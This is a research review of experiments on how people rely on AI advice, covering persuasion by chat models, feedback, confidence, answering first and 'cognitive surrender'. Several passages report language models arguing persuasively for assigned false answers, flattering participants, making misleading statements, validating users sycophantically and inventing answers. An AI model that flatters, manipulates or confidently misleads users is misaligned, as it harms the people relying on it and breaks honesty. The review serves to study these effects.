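The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth discussion, the adviser always contradicted the participant's first answer. Some participants got feedback, which showed them the correct answer after each discussion. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth discussion.

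| Experiment and form of advice | Feedback | Average confidence in first answer | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chat with a model | yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chat with a model | no | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chat with a model | yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chat with a model | no | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
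| 3: one-line hint | no | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chat with a model | yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: chat with a person | yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants who got feedback relied more on a model that had been right. Without feedback, the model's track record made no measurable difference, since chance could explain the gap between 38% and 48%. The third experiment is the best evidence for this, because it assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two used separate groups at different times.

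Many people kept following a bad adviser even when they got feedback. In the first experiment, 61% accepted the fifth answer from a model that had been wrong four times in a row, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. These participants were so unsure of their first answers that about 40% might have switched by guessing. But with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other answer.

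Feedback helped people tell a good adviser from a bad one, but it also made them more likely to follow a good adviser's first mistake. In the third experiment, the fifth piece of advice was always wrong, and participants had been very sure of the right answer. With feedback, 67% abandoned that answer to follow the helpful adviser, compared with 38% without feedback.

Their decision to switch was more reasonable than it looks. The first four questions included two that each participant had answered confidently and wrongly, so participants learned from the feedback that their own confidence was a poor guide and that the adviser was good. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two lessons.

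Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The fourth experiment clearly supports the high start, since 83% of participants who disagreed with the model in their first discussion adopted its answer. The evidence that a good record adds nothing is weaker, because most of the model's answers in the first discussion were true, but only half were in the fifth. When the researchers compared discussions with the same mix of true and false answers, a helpful record raised adoption from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), although another reasonable comparison left the rise uncertain (p = 0.10).

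### Chat compared with a bare hint

In the third experiment, some participants had a conversation and others got a one-line message stating "the correct answer". In the fifth round, where the advice was always wrong, 42% of those who had a conversation adopted it, compared with 17% of those who got the message. This result alone suggests that conversation makes people more likely to follow wrong advice.

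The earlier rounds also included correct advice. The results below, again with d′ added, are for participants who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser.

| Form of advice | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% | −0.2 |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.9 |

Conversation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, but the increase was much larger for right advice. At these rates, people would do better with the conversation than with the hint if the AI was right in more than about 22% of disagreements.

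This comparison was exploratory. Each participant got only right advice or only wrong advice in these rounds, so the two columns come from different people. In the first round, those who chatted adopted right and wrong advice about equally often (65% and 59%), and the gap appeared only later. The hint also came without reasons, so the benefit might come from seeing any argument at all, and a written explanation might have worked just as well.

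The model's own behaviour may account for some of the benefit. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 had to defend a false answer to someone who disagreed, it gave up the answer in 11% of conversations, and in those conversations it rarely persuaded anyone. It almost never gave up a true answer. GPT-5 never gave up an answer in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused most of GPT-4.5's concessions. If newer models defend wrong answers more steadily, users will lose a useful sign that an answer may be wrong.

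Two other experiments let people chat about an AI's reasoning, and neither found that this helped them tell good advice from bad. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided on loan applications with advice from an AI. Some explored its reasons on a dashboard and others through a conversation. Those who used the conversation trusted the AI somewhat more and understood it better, but people relied too much on the AI with either interface, and more so when a language model ran the conversation.

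*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a fixed list of questions and answers. The 42 participants predicted demand for rental bikes using a deliberately flawed model. After practising with feedback, both groups made smaller errors than the model (an average of 99 bikes, compared with the model's 121), and the groups did not differ. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from chat, especially as participants used the help only modestly.

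### When true claims have an advantage

Jones and colleagues also pooled the first and fifth discussions from all four experiments, leaving out the rounds in which an adviser's record was correlated with whether its current answer was right. When participants disagreed with the model, they adopted 81% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3.

Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had been very sure of their first answer. According to the statistical model, participants who had been 50% confident would adopt right advice 83% of the time and wrong advice 82% of the time. At 90% confidence, the figures would be 77% and 60%. Confidence reduced the adoption of wrong advice much more than that of right advice, perhaps because people whose first answer was right more often had good reasons to use in the discussion. In the third experiment,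 confident participants showed no such advantage with bare hints, which gave them no argument to test.

This offers little reassurance about ordinary use. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask an assistant about things they are unsure of. It also isn't certain that truth itself made the difference, because a model may argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, which was usually the true one on these questions.

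### Language models and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all five discussions, participants ended up with the answer assigned to their adviser 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human. These figures include discussions in which participants agreed with the adviser from the start. In first discussions that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for humans.

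The human advisers were other paid participants, who had to defend a randomly assigned answer regardless of what they believed. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the model. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. More knowledgeable advisers, such as physics teachers, might have done much better. The experiment also didn't test source labels, since participants weren't told whether their adviser was a person. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI, but those who talked to a person could only guess.

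In the fifth discussion, participants adopted 78% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, giving a d′ of 0.4. With human advisers they adopted 65% and 33%, giving a d′ of 0.8. The difference in d′ could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Taken at face value, these rates would make the model the better adviser only if it was right in more than about 70% of disagreements. Participants may have found it easier to reject the human advisers' wrong answers because the advisers were least convincing when they had to defend a false answer they had themselves rejected at the start.

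Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they may have given in more easily than people with something to lose. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used real incentives for a decision that affected other people. Its participants preferred a model's advice to a human's in live chat, but neither kind of advice changed what they did. That may be because of the incentives, or because people are surer of how generous they want to be than of facts such as whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball.

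### Flattery and the effort of arguing back

Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against those of human raters, to see which tactics were associated with success. Flattery was the most consistent predictor. When the adviser's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of eventual agreement were about 2.5 times as high, controlling for how the participant had opened the conversation. Misleading statements were also associated with success. Appeals to authority were associated with failure when analyzed alone, but not when the analysis included the other tactics.

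These results don't show that flattery persuades, because it was not assigned at random. The model may have flattered people who already seemed friendly or open to persuasion. GPT-5 flattered in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most participants. Flattery therefore can't be the main reason these conversations were so effective.

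In everyday use, assistants may more often flatter people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people had more trust in a model's ability and integrity when it validated them unconditionally. Such an assistant may never contradict a user's wrong first answer, so the user has no correction to accept or reject.

In the first three experiments, participants with a higher need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. Those who scored one standard deviation higher adopted the adviser's answer about 4 percentage points less often. This was the clearest result among ten traits, but the link with switching was borderline after correction for the number tested (p = 0.054). It reflects resistance to persuasion in general and doesn't show that these people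 were better at spotting wrong answers. Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject more highly were no harder to persuade.

### The look and sound of a conversation

A text can also look like part of a conversation even when the reader can't reply to it. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments from 2023 in which over 1,200 people received the same short passages in one of three forms: typed out by a chatbot, read aloud by a voice assistant, or shown on an encyclopaedia page. Half of the passages contained errors, such as advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so that it would not notice you.

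Participants distinguished accurate from inaccurate passages less well when they heard them than when they read them in the encyclopaedia. They also did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopaedia in the second experiment, but not clearly so in the first. Brand names such as ChatGPT and Wikipedia made no difference.

Processing fluency can't explain this. Participants found the chatbot's text as easy to take in as the encyclopaedia's and the spoken passages harder, yet they rated the spoken passages more credible than the encyclopaedia's. Social presence is a more plausible explanation, since both the chatbot and the voice assistant scored higher on it. But the researchers only measured social presence and did not vary it, so they couldn't establish whether it affected credibility.

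Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern with 405 Polish readers. The readers found true health claims equally credible in every format, but they rated the credibility of false ones 2.17 out of 5 in an online article, 2.56 in a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 in a forum post. The effect is therefore not specific to AI. It may not come from conversation either, because the article had a photograph and the forum user's name suggested medical expertise. The study also tested only two false claims. Both studies measured credibility, and their participants only read, watched or listened.

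The style of the voice seems to matter little for spoken advice. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms and chose among three diagnoses. An AI symptom checker then confirmed or contradicted their choice, using a warm, human-like voice with breaths and hesitations for half of the cases and a flat, mechanical voice for the other half. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% of those where it confirmed their choice.

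Participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, though no more competent, and the voice had no detectable effect on how often they switched. The interval for this result is extremely wide, mainly because hardly anyone switched after confirmation. For contradictions alone, the study's estimates imply that the odds of switching were about 16% higher with the human-like voice, a small difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers did not score diagnoses as correct or incorrect, so the study doesn't measure how well participants could tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

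### Answering before seeing the advice

Advice that comes first can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans Amazon products with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews. The summary influenced opinions more when people saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more.

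Designers could therefore ask users to answer first. People who have already examined the evidence can compare the advice with their own answer, which may protect them when the advice is wrong. But they can also anchor on their own answer and may reject correct advice to defend it. The dermatologists described earlier all answered first, and they seldom changed a wrong answer when the advice was right.

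In one experiment from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. For some pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the photographs. For others, participants answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change.

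When participants answered before seeing the advice, they kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong, and kept a wrong answer 41% of the time when the advice was right. They told good advice from bad far better than the dermatologists did. Kokje and colleagues report that overreliance and underreliance were both lower than when the advice appeared immediately.

That count leaves out cases where a participant's first answer already matched a wrong verdict, because no advice appeared in those cases. Counting every pair changes the result. The table is calculated from the paper's percentages.

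| When the advice appeared | Answer matched AI when it was right | Answer matched AI when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet (first answers) | 89.4% | 25.6% | 1.9 |
| With the photographs | 94.0% | 28.3% | 2.1 |
| After a contradicting first answer | 95.7% | 37.6% | 2.0 |

By this measure, answering first did not protect participants against wrong advice. They agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy (93.2%) did not differ clearly from that with immediate advice (92.3%). Perhaps they took the advice as a warning that they had made a mistake, since it appeared only when it contradicted them. Because the design changed both when advice appeared and whether it always appeared, it can't show what answering first would do if advice always followed. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only three face pairs per person in each condition.

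Committing to an answer first does not always protect people from a persuasive adviser, either. In the study by Jones and colleagues, all participants answered before discussing anything, and many still gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of.

The AI in the face-matching experiment was accurate enough that participants would have made more errors if they had kept their first answers more often. Its advice contradicted 338 wrong first answers and 192 right ones. If participants had switched 10 percentage points less often in both situations, they would have avoided about 19 new errors but missed about 34 corrections.

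## Does confidence in one's own reasoning reduce reliance?

The evidence mostly suggests that confident people rely less on AI advice. People switch answers less often when they are surer of their own, and those who consider themselves experts usually follow AI advice less than others do. But rejecting advice helps only when the advice is wrong. Most of the studies also measured people's belief in themselves without changing it, and researchers use the word "confidence" for several different things.

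### Five things that "confidence" can mean

Suppose a woman doing her own tax return decides that she can deduct a train fare. Her answer confidence is how sure she is of that decision, say 90%. Her self-assessed ability is how good she thinks she is at tax questions in general, and her actual ability is the share of such questions she gets right. Her need for cognition is how much she enjoys effortful thinking. She might enjoy working through the rules and still get them wrong, or doubt conclusions that are correct.

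She may also be good or bad at knowing when she is right, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. She is good at this if most of the answers she feels sure about are right and most of those she doubts are wrong, even if her overall score is poor.

The formula given earlier for weighing numerical advice predicts that self-belief lowers reliance. So does the rule for yes-or-no questions, that a user should switch only if the assistant's accuracy is higher than the user's own confidence. Self-assessed ability contains no information about whether a particular piece of advice is right, so it should make people accept less right advice as well as less wrong advice. Answer confidence changes from one question to the next, so it can help people reject wrong advice in particular, as long as they are right more often when they are more confident.

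Suppose two users each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and feel 80% sure of every answer. They know that an assistant gets 70 of the 100 right, so both keep all their own answers. One user gets 80 right, ten more than if she had followed the assistant. The other gets only 58 right, twelve fewer than if he had followed it. The two would look identical in a study that recorded only their confidence and how often they followed advice.

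If the weaker user learned how poor his answers were, he would follow the assistant every time and get 70 right. He could do better, without learning more about the subject, if he knew which of his answers to keep. Suppose he feels sure of 20 answers and gets 18 right, and feels unsure of the other 80 and gets 40 right. If he keeps the 20 and follows the assistant on the rest, he gets 18 + 56 = 74 right, assuming the assistant is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

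### Surer answers, fewer switches

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 36% of the time when it was 5. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, after the analysis accounted for whether the student and the AI were right. (The odds are the chance of adopting it divided by the chance of not adopting it.)

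The researchers decided on this analysis after the experiment, and it covers few people. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the analysis does not show better use of the AI, because resisting advice is harmful when the advice is right. These students had little reason to resist, because they solved only 37% of the puzzles alone, despite an average confidence of 3.66 out of 5, and they saw on screen that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

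A larger experiment found the same tendency. Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, asked 216 people in Britain to judge from medical data whether patients had heart disease, and from match statistics whether the home team had won a football match. Participants earned 20 pence for each correct answer. They rated their confidence in each first answer from 0 to 100 and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them, which happened 2,669 times. Each extra point of confidence went with a drop of 0.49 percentage points in the chance of switching to the AI's answer, so someone who rated their confidence at 80 would switch about 20 percentage points less often than someone who rated it at 40.

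This tendency did not help participants keep the right answers. The paper gives the share of disagreements in which people switched and the share in which they ended up right. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures are enough to work out how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

| Task | AI right when it disagreed | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
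|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| Football | 69% | 38% | 37% |

People accepted wrong advice as readily as right advice in both tasks. This suggests that their confidence was probably a poor guide to who was right, at least when they and the AI disagreed. If their confident answers had been right much more often than their doubtful ones, they would have kept a larger share of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Nobody told them the correct answers during the tasks, so they could not learn when to trust themselves.

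Participants also followed the AI less in football, even though it had the larger advantage over them there. Confidence does not explain this, because the tasks still differed by 18 points after the analysis accounted for how sure participants were of each answer. People may have beliefs about what an AI can know about football that are unrelated to their view of their own answer.

Confidence predicted reliance better in the conversations that Jones and colleagues ran than among the people judging football matches, who saw only a prediction. Perhaps this was because participants in the conversations could argue back.

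In the dermatology study described earlier, Küper and colleagues expected trust in the AI to affect reliance most among doctors who were unsure of their first rating. Doctors with more trust did rely on the AI slightly more, but confidence did not alter this link (p = 0.88). This result is compatible with the other two experiments, because confident doctors could still rely on the AI less at every level of trust.

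The measure of confidence was also indirect. The researchers counted any rating within 20 points of either end of the scale as confident, rather than asking the doctors how sure they were. The formula for the weight of advice also uses this rating. If a doctor rates a lesion at 95 and the AI rates it at 80, both consider it malignant, but the doctor would have to become less sure to score as relying on the AI.

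### People who consider themselves experts

People's opinion of their own skill may affect how much they rely on AI advice, even when they are no surer of a particular answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two sound options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. The AI recommended only sound options, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

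Before the task, participants rated their own financial skills. Among those who got AI advice on every decision, the people with the highest self-ratings (roughly the top 30%) switched to the AI's recommendation 38% of the time in the last two decisions, compared with 73% for everyone else. Some of this difference was harmless, because a participant who had already picked one sound option lost nothing by refusing the other. But even after the researchers accounted for whether the first choice was sound and how confident participants were in it, the odds of switching in the high-rating group were about a third of the odds for everyone else.

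The refusals sometimes left people with a worse option. In the later decisions, self-rated experts who had started with a poor option switched to the AI's better one only 41% of the time.

Wolczynski and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to an AI that stayed silent on two of the earlier decisions, though they did not randomly assign self-belief. The researchers told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they had chosen the silent decisions at random. Self-rated experts accepted 53% of the final recommendations with this AI, compared with 38% without the silences. Everyone else accepted 68%, compared with 73%, a drop that could be due to chance. The silences had no detectable effect on how sure the self-rated experts were of their own answers. Changing how an adviser behaves can therefore make self-rated experts more receptive without lowering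 their opinion of themselves.

The researchers attribute this to a lower mental burden, since self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI was sometimes silent. But they estimate that burden explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. They also conclude that participants' responses to the silences depended on how competent they believed they were rather than on their actual competence, because measured accuracy did not predict those responses. This does not show that skilled and unskilled people rely on advice equally. The AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment also can't show whether self-rated experts would have been better at catching it.

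Professional expertise can also lead people to reject useful advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite work by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The dermatologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI. They adopted less of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, as one would expect if they simply accepted less advice overall. Yet doctors with more than five years of experience were hardly more accurate in their first ratings (64.1%) than those with five years or fewer (63.5%). Experience may have raised their opinion of their skill more than their actual skill at this task, but this is a guess, because Küper and colleagues did not ask the doctors how good they thought they were.

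Jones and colleagues found that people who think highly of their own knowledge do not always resist advice. A five-minute conversation may give an adviser more ways to overcome such resistance than a written recommendation does.

Self-confidence can also affect trust and reliance in opposite ways. *Knowing About Knowing* cites an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a task trusted an assistant more but relied on it less. Researchers who used only a trust questionnaire would have expected these people to rely on the assistant most.

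### People who overrate themselves

If confidence in one's own reasoning reduces reliance, we would expect people who overrate themselves to reject advice they need. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 participants answered six logical-reasoning questions and could revise each answer after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of the six. They then estimated their final score. Those who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it correctly. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the overestimators had adopted the advice 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate estimators.

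The paper concludes that overestimating one's performance leads to underreliance, but the way the researchers formed the groups weakens this conclusion. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four questions right. One followed good advice and did get four, so she counts as accurate. The other refused the same advice and got two, so he counts as overestimating himself. Their estimates are the same, and he is in a different group only because he refused the advice.

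Another result suggests that the grouping is at fault. When the AI was wrong, the overestimators kept only 27% of their right answers, compared with 41% for the accurate group and 67% for people who underestimated their score. People who trusted themselves too much should have kept these answers. The result makes much more sense if the groups differ mainly in score rather than self-belief, since giving up a right answer lowers a person's score.

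The researchers also tested a remedy by randomly assigning about half of the participants to a tutorial with four more questions, which showed the right answers and explained any mistakes. Everyone then answered another six questions with the AI. The table shows averages for the people in the tutorial group who had misjudged their first score.

| Measure | Had overestimated: before | After | Had underestimated: before | After |
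|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice when first answer was wrong | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept right answer when advice was wrong | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |
| Final accuracy | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |

These people also estimated their score more accurately after the tutorial, with an average error of 1.1 questions, down from 1.7. The losses for underestimators met the study's strict threshold for significance, but the gains for overestimators did not. The paper suggests that underestimators may have learned that they were better than they had thought and felt superior to the AI as a result.

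Chance may explain much of this pattern. With only six questions, some people count as underestimators because they got a lucky first score, and others as overestimators because they got an unlucky one. On the next six questions, both groups' scores will tend to move back towards the average, with or without a tutorial. Errors in estimating one's score should also shrink by chance, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. A fairer test compares everyone randomly given the tutorial with everyone who was not, and these groups did not differ clearly in accuracy or reliance on the second set of questions.

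People can also feel superior to an AI because they underestimate it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a training exercise based on debugging an AI system, and its participants tended to underestimate the AI's performance. The paper suggests that this could also cause underreliance, but says the link needs more research. Correcting the mistake would require giving these users better information about the AI's record rather than lowering their opinion of themselves.

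### What only random assignment can show

Differences other than confidence could explain why surer people rely less on advice. People tend to be surer of an answer when the question is easy, when they have spent longer on it or when they remember a source. Any of these could also make them keep their answer, regardless of how sure they feel. People who rate themselves highly may also differ from others in age, knowledge or attitude to computers. Statistical controls account only for the differences that researchers measured.

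Researchers could isolate the effect of self-assessed ability by changing it at random. After a practice test, they could tell a random half of the participants that they had done well and the other half that they had done badly, whatever their scores, and explain the deception after the study. Everyone would then receive the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The two groups would be equally skilled on average, so a difference in how often they followed the advice would come from their beliefs about their own ability. If the theory is right, the group told they had done well would follow both right and wrong advice less often, with little change in d′.

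Researchers could give participants truthful feedback on their own answers to test whether an accurate view of their ability helps them choose when to follow advice. The feedback would have to leave out the AI's answers, because feedback on those also changes people's opinion of the AI. Training would improve participants' skill as well as change their opinion of it, so researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

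None of the experiments described so far changed only how participants rated their own ability. The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* also taught people to solve the problems and showed them their own mistakes and some of the AI's. The feedback from Jones and colleagues and the accuracy figures from Zonca and colleagues covered the adviser as well as the participants.

Researchers also need to measure people's confidence before they see the advice, because the advice can change it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed.

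### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), to which Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it themselves, as when they use a calculator. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better at the task than the user.

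Their three experiments used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult or ignore an assistant based on GPT-4o that appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification.

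Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no assistant. The others could consult one, and did so on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access to it solved 71.0% of those where it would give the right answer and 31.5% of those where it would give the wrong one.

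The 79.8% overstates how many people the assistant misled, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The experiment did not record people's answers before they consulted the assistant, so the fall in accuracy is a better guide. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points across all the puzzles the assistant got wrong, including those on which people never consulted it. If the assistant made no difference on those, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. On the same assumption, consulting it when it was right raised accuracy by about 46 points. Although the assistant was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those who worked alone.

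The term "surrender" also describes how people think, but the measure depends on their final answers. In pooled data from all three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which counts as surrender. They replaced its answer with the right one 19.7% of the time, which counts as offloading, and with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Someone would count as having surrendered even if they had already arrived at 10 cents and asked the assistant to check, or had studied its justification carefully and found it convincing.

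In Study 2, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In Study 3, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often people followed the assistant when they consulted it, and the d′ calculated from those rates.

| Study and group | Followed right answer | Followed wrong answer | d′ |
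|---|---|---|---|
| 1: with assistant | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| 3: no payment per answer or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| 3: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

Time pressure lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people chose between right and wrong advice. With payment and feedback, people chose better, rejecting more than twice as many wrong answers and following slightly more right ones. They had probably thought harder about the puzzles. On the one puzzle that each participant solved without the assistant, accuracy was 64.2% with payment and feedback and 42.4% without.

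This success looks smaller when compared with unaided accuracy. With payment and feedback, participants solved 81.0% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Their average of about 63% was no better than the 64% they solved alone. The other group averaged about 50% with the assistant, compared with 42% alone. People who could solve most of the puzzles alone had less to gain from an assistant that was wrong half the time, and more right answers to lose. Even the more careful group, when they asked for the assistant's answer and it was wrong, followed it 57.7% of the time.

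Shaw and Nave combined payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Payment gave people a reason to think, while feedback could have shown them that the assistant was unreliable or given them a better idea of their own ability. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants how good they thought they were at such puzzles, so the experiment also can't show whether self-assessed ability played a part.

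### Intelligence, enjoyment of thinking and trust

After the puzzles, participants answered questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The table shows how the odds of following the assistant differed for each one-standard-deviation increase in score. A ratio above 1 means that people with higher scores were more likely to follow it.

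| Trait | Study 1: followed wrong answers | Study 2: followed right or wrong answers | All studies: followed a wrong answer instead of correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | no clear link | 0.37 |
| Need for cognition | no clear link | no clear link | 0.46 |

Trust is the only trait consistently linked to following the assistant's advice. People filled in the trust questionnaire afterwards, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

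The pooled analysis suggests that both fluid intelligence and need for cognition help people avoid following wrong answers, although neither did so consistently in the separate studies. The main text gives no separate results on these traits for Study 3. The pooled analysis has more data, but it also uses a different outcome. It compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who replaced it with the right one, so people who are good at the puzzles have an advantage even if they are no more sceptical of AI.

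Need for cognition may have more to do with whether people ask for help than with how they treat the answer. In Study 1, people who enjoyed thinking more consulted the assistant less often, so they were misled less by its wrong answers but also benefited less from its right ones. In other research, Küper and colleagues found no link between need for cognition and either trust or reliance among dermatologists, while Jones and colleagues linked it to slight resistance to persuasion.

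None of these traits is the same as confidence in one's own reasoning. A person can do well on an intelligence test while doubting every answer, or enjoy puzzles while knowing they are bad at them. Shaw and Nave list users' confidence in their own reasoning, the AI's apparent authority, and the format and fluency of its answers as likely influences on surrender, but their experiments varied none of these. They attribute surrender partly to the AI's "fluent, confident outputs", but no group in their experiments received the same answers in clumsy or hesitant wording.

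## What AI advice does to users' confidence in themselves

AI advice can change how confident people are in themselves, although studies that link self-belief to reliance usually treat self-belief as the cause. Measuring confidence after the advice can't show whether the confidence or the reliance came first. In *Knowing About Knowing*, for example, participants estimated their score after working with the AI, and that experience could have influenced the estimate.

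The two effects can hide each other. Suppose people who are 40% sure of an answer always ask an assistant, people who are 70% sure never do, and the assistant's reply makes the first group 70% sure. A researcher who measures confidence only at the end will find no link between confidence and asking, although initial confidence determined who asked.

Advice can also make people more confident in an answer without changing how they rate their own ability, just as someone who looks up a phone number becomes sure of the number without thinking any better of their memory.

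### When the advice is almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers. GPT-5.5 and two other leading models also got the vehicle wrong but often answered the other questions correctly, so the experiments don't show how reliable assistants are in general.

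In Study 1a, one group could send each question to the model and the other had no AI. Because the live model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, Study 1b used stored answers. Studies 2 to 4 added payments for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 4 showed the advice automatically, while participants in the other studies had to request it.

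| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payments | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payments | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payments | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payments | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payments | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payments | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

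People with AI almost never declined to answer, and without payments they were right about a third as often as people without AI. The extra wrong answers came partly from people who would otherwise have declined and partly from people who would otherwise have been right, in about equal numbers in Study 2 without payments.

The low scores with AI are close to what people would get by copying every answer. Of the 18 stored answers, one was correct under the marking scheme (a green turtle) and a second was arguably correct (a white football kit with blue trim), so someone who copied them all would score between 6% and 11%.

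Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. Studies 3 and 4 were otherwise identical, and their refusal rates with AI were within a percentage point of each other. This is not very surprising, because participants in Study 3 who could ask for advice did so on about five of the six questions without payments and four and a half with payments.

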